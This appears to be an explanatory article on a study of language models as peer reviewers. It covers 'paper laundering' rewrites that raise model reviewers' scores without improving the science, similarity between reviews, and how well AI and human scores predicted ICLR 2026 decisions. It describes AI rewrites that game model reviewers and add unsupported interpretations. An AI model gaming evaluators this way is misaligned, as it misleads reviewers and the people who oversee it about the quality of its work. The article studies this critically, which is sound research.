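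Baumann and colleagues call this "paper laundering" because they consider most of the changes cosmetic. The rewritten papers contained more cautious words, such as "may" and "suggests", and more emphatic ones, such as "strong" and "robust". Some changes were more than cosmetic, but most of these added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. The rewritten papers also became more like one another.

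Some of the 0.45-point increase may be deserved, because rewriting can make papers clearer. Baumann and colleagues reply that unsupervised rewriting aims at the reviewer's preferences and leaves the science unchanged. That is a reason for concern, but the analysis of wording can't show how much of the increase was undeserved. To measure that, people would need to rate the original and rewritten versions without knowing which was which.

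Language models tend to make the same mistakes, so a rewrite that raises one model's score may also raise the others', whereas a trick that works on one human reviewer may fail on the next. In the experiment, rewrites by GPT models also raised Claude's scores, which supports this argument. A developer therefore can't rely on a panel of similar models to stop a policy from gaming its reward.

Baumann and colleagues also found that model reviews resemble one another more than human reviews do. They converted each review into a list of numbers representing its meaning and style, then compared the lists using a similarity measure that gives identical texts a score of 1.

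| Average similarity | Human reviews | Model reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of the same paper | 0.811 | 0.882 |
| Reviews of different papers, GPT-5.1 | 0.470 | 0.646 |
| Reviews of different papers, Claude | 0.470 | 0.553 |

The phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%. Shared style explains some of the similarity, but probably not all of it. When the researchers compared only the weaknesses and questions in reviews of the same paper, the contrast with human reviews was stronger.

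These comparisons used 60 papers and a single reviewing prompt. Among the 75,800 reviews that ICLR 2026 received, the difference was much smaller. Reviews that a detector classed as fully AI-generated had an average similarity of 0.486 across papers, compared with 0.467 for the rest. Reviewers may use a wider range of models and prompts, and the detector may have missed some AI reviews.

Baumann and colleagues used the same reviews to measure how well human and AI scores predicted ICLR's decisions on 8,015 papers with at least one review of each kind. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82.2% of the time, compared with 71.0% for the average AI score.

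The AI scores therefore contained useful information, but less than the human ones. The comparison favours the human scores, though, because only about a fifth of the conference's reviews were AI-generated. A typical paper's human average included more ratings, which made it less noisy and probably gave it more influence on the decision. A fairer test would compare one randomly chosen review of each kind per paper.
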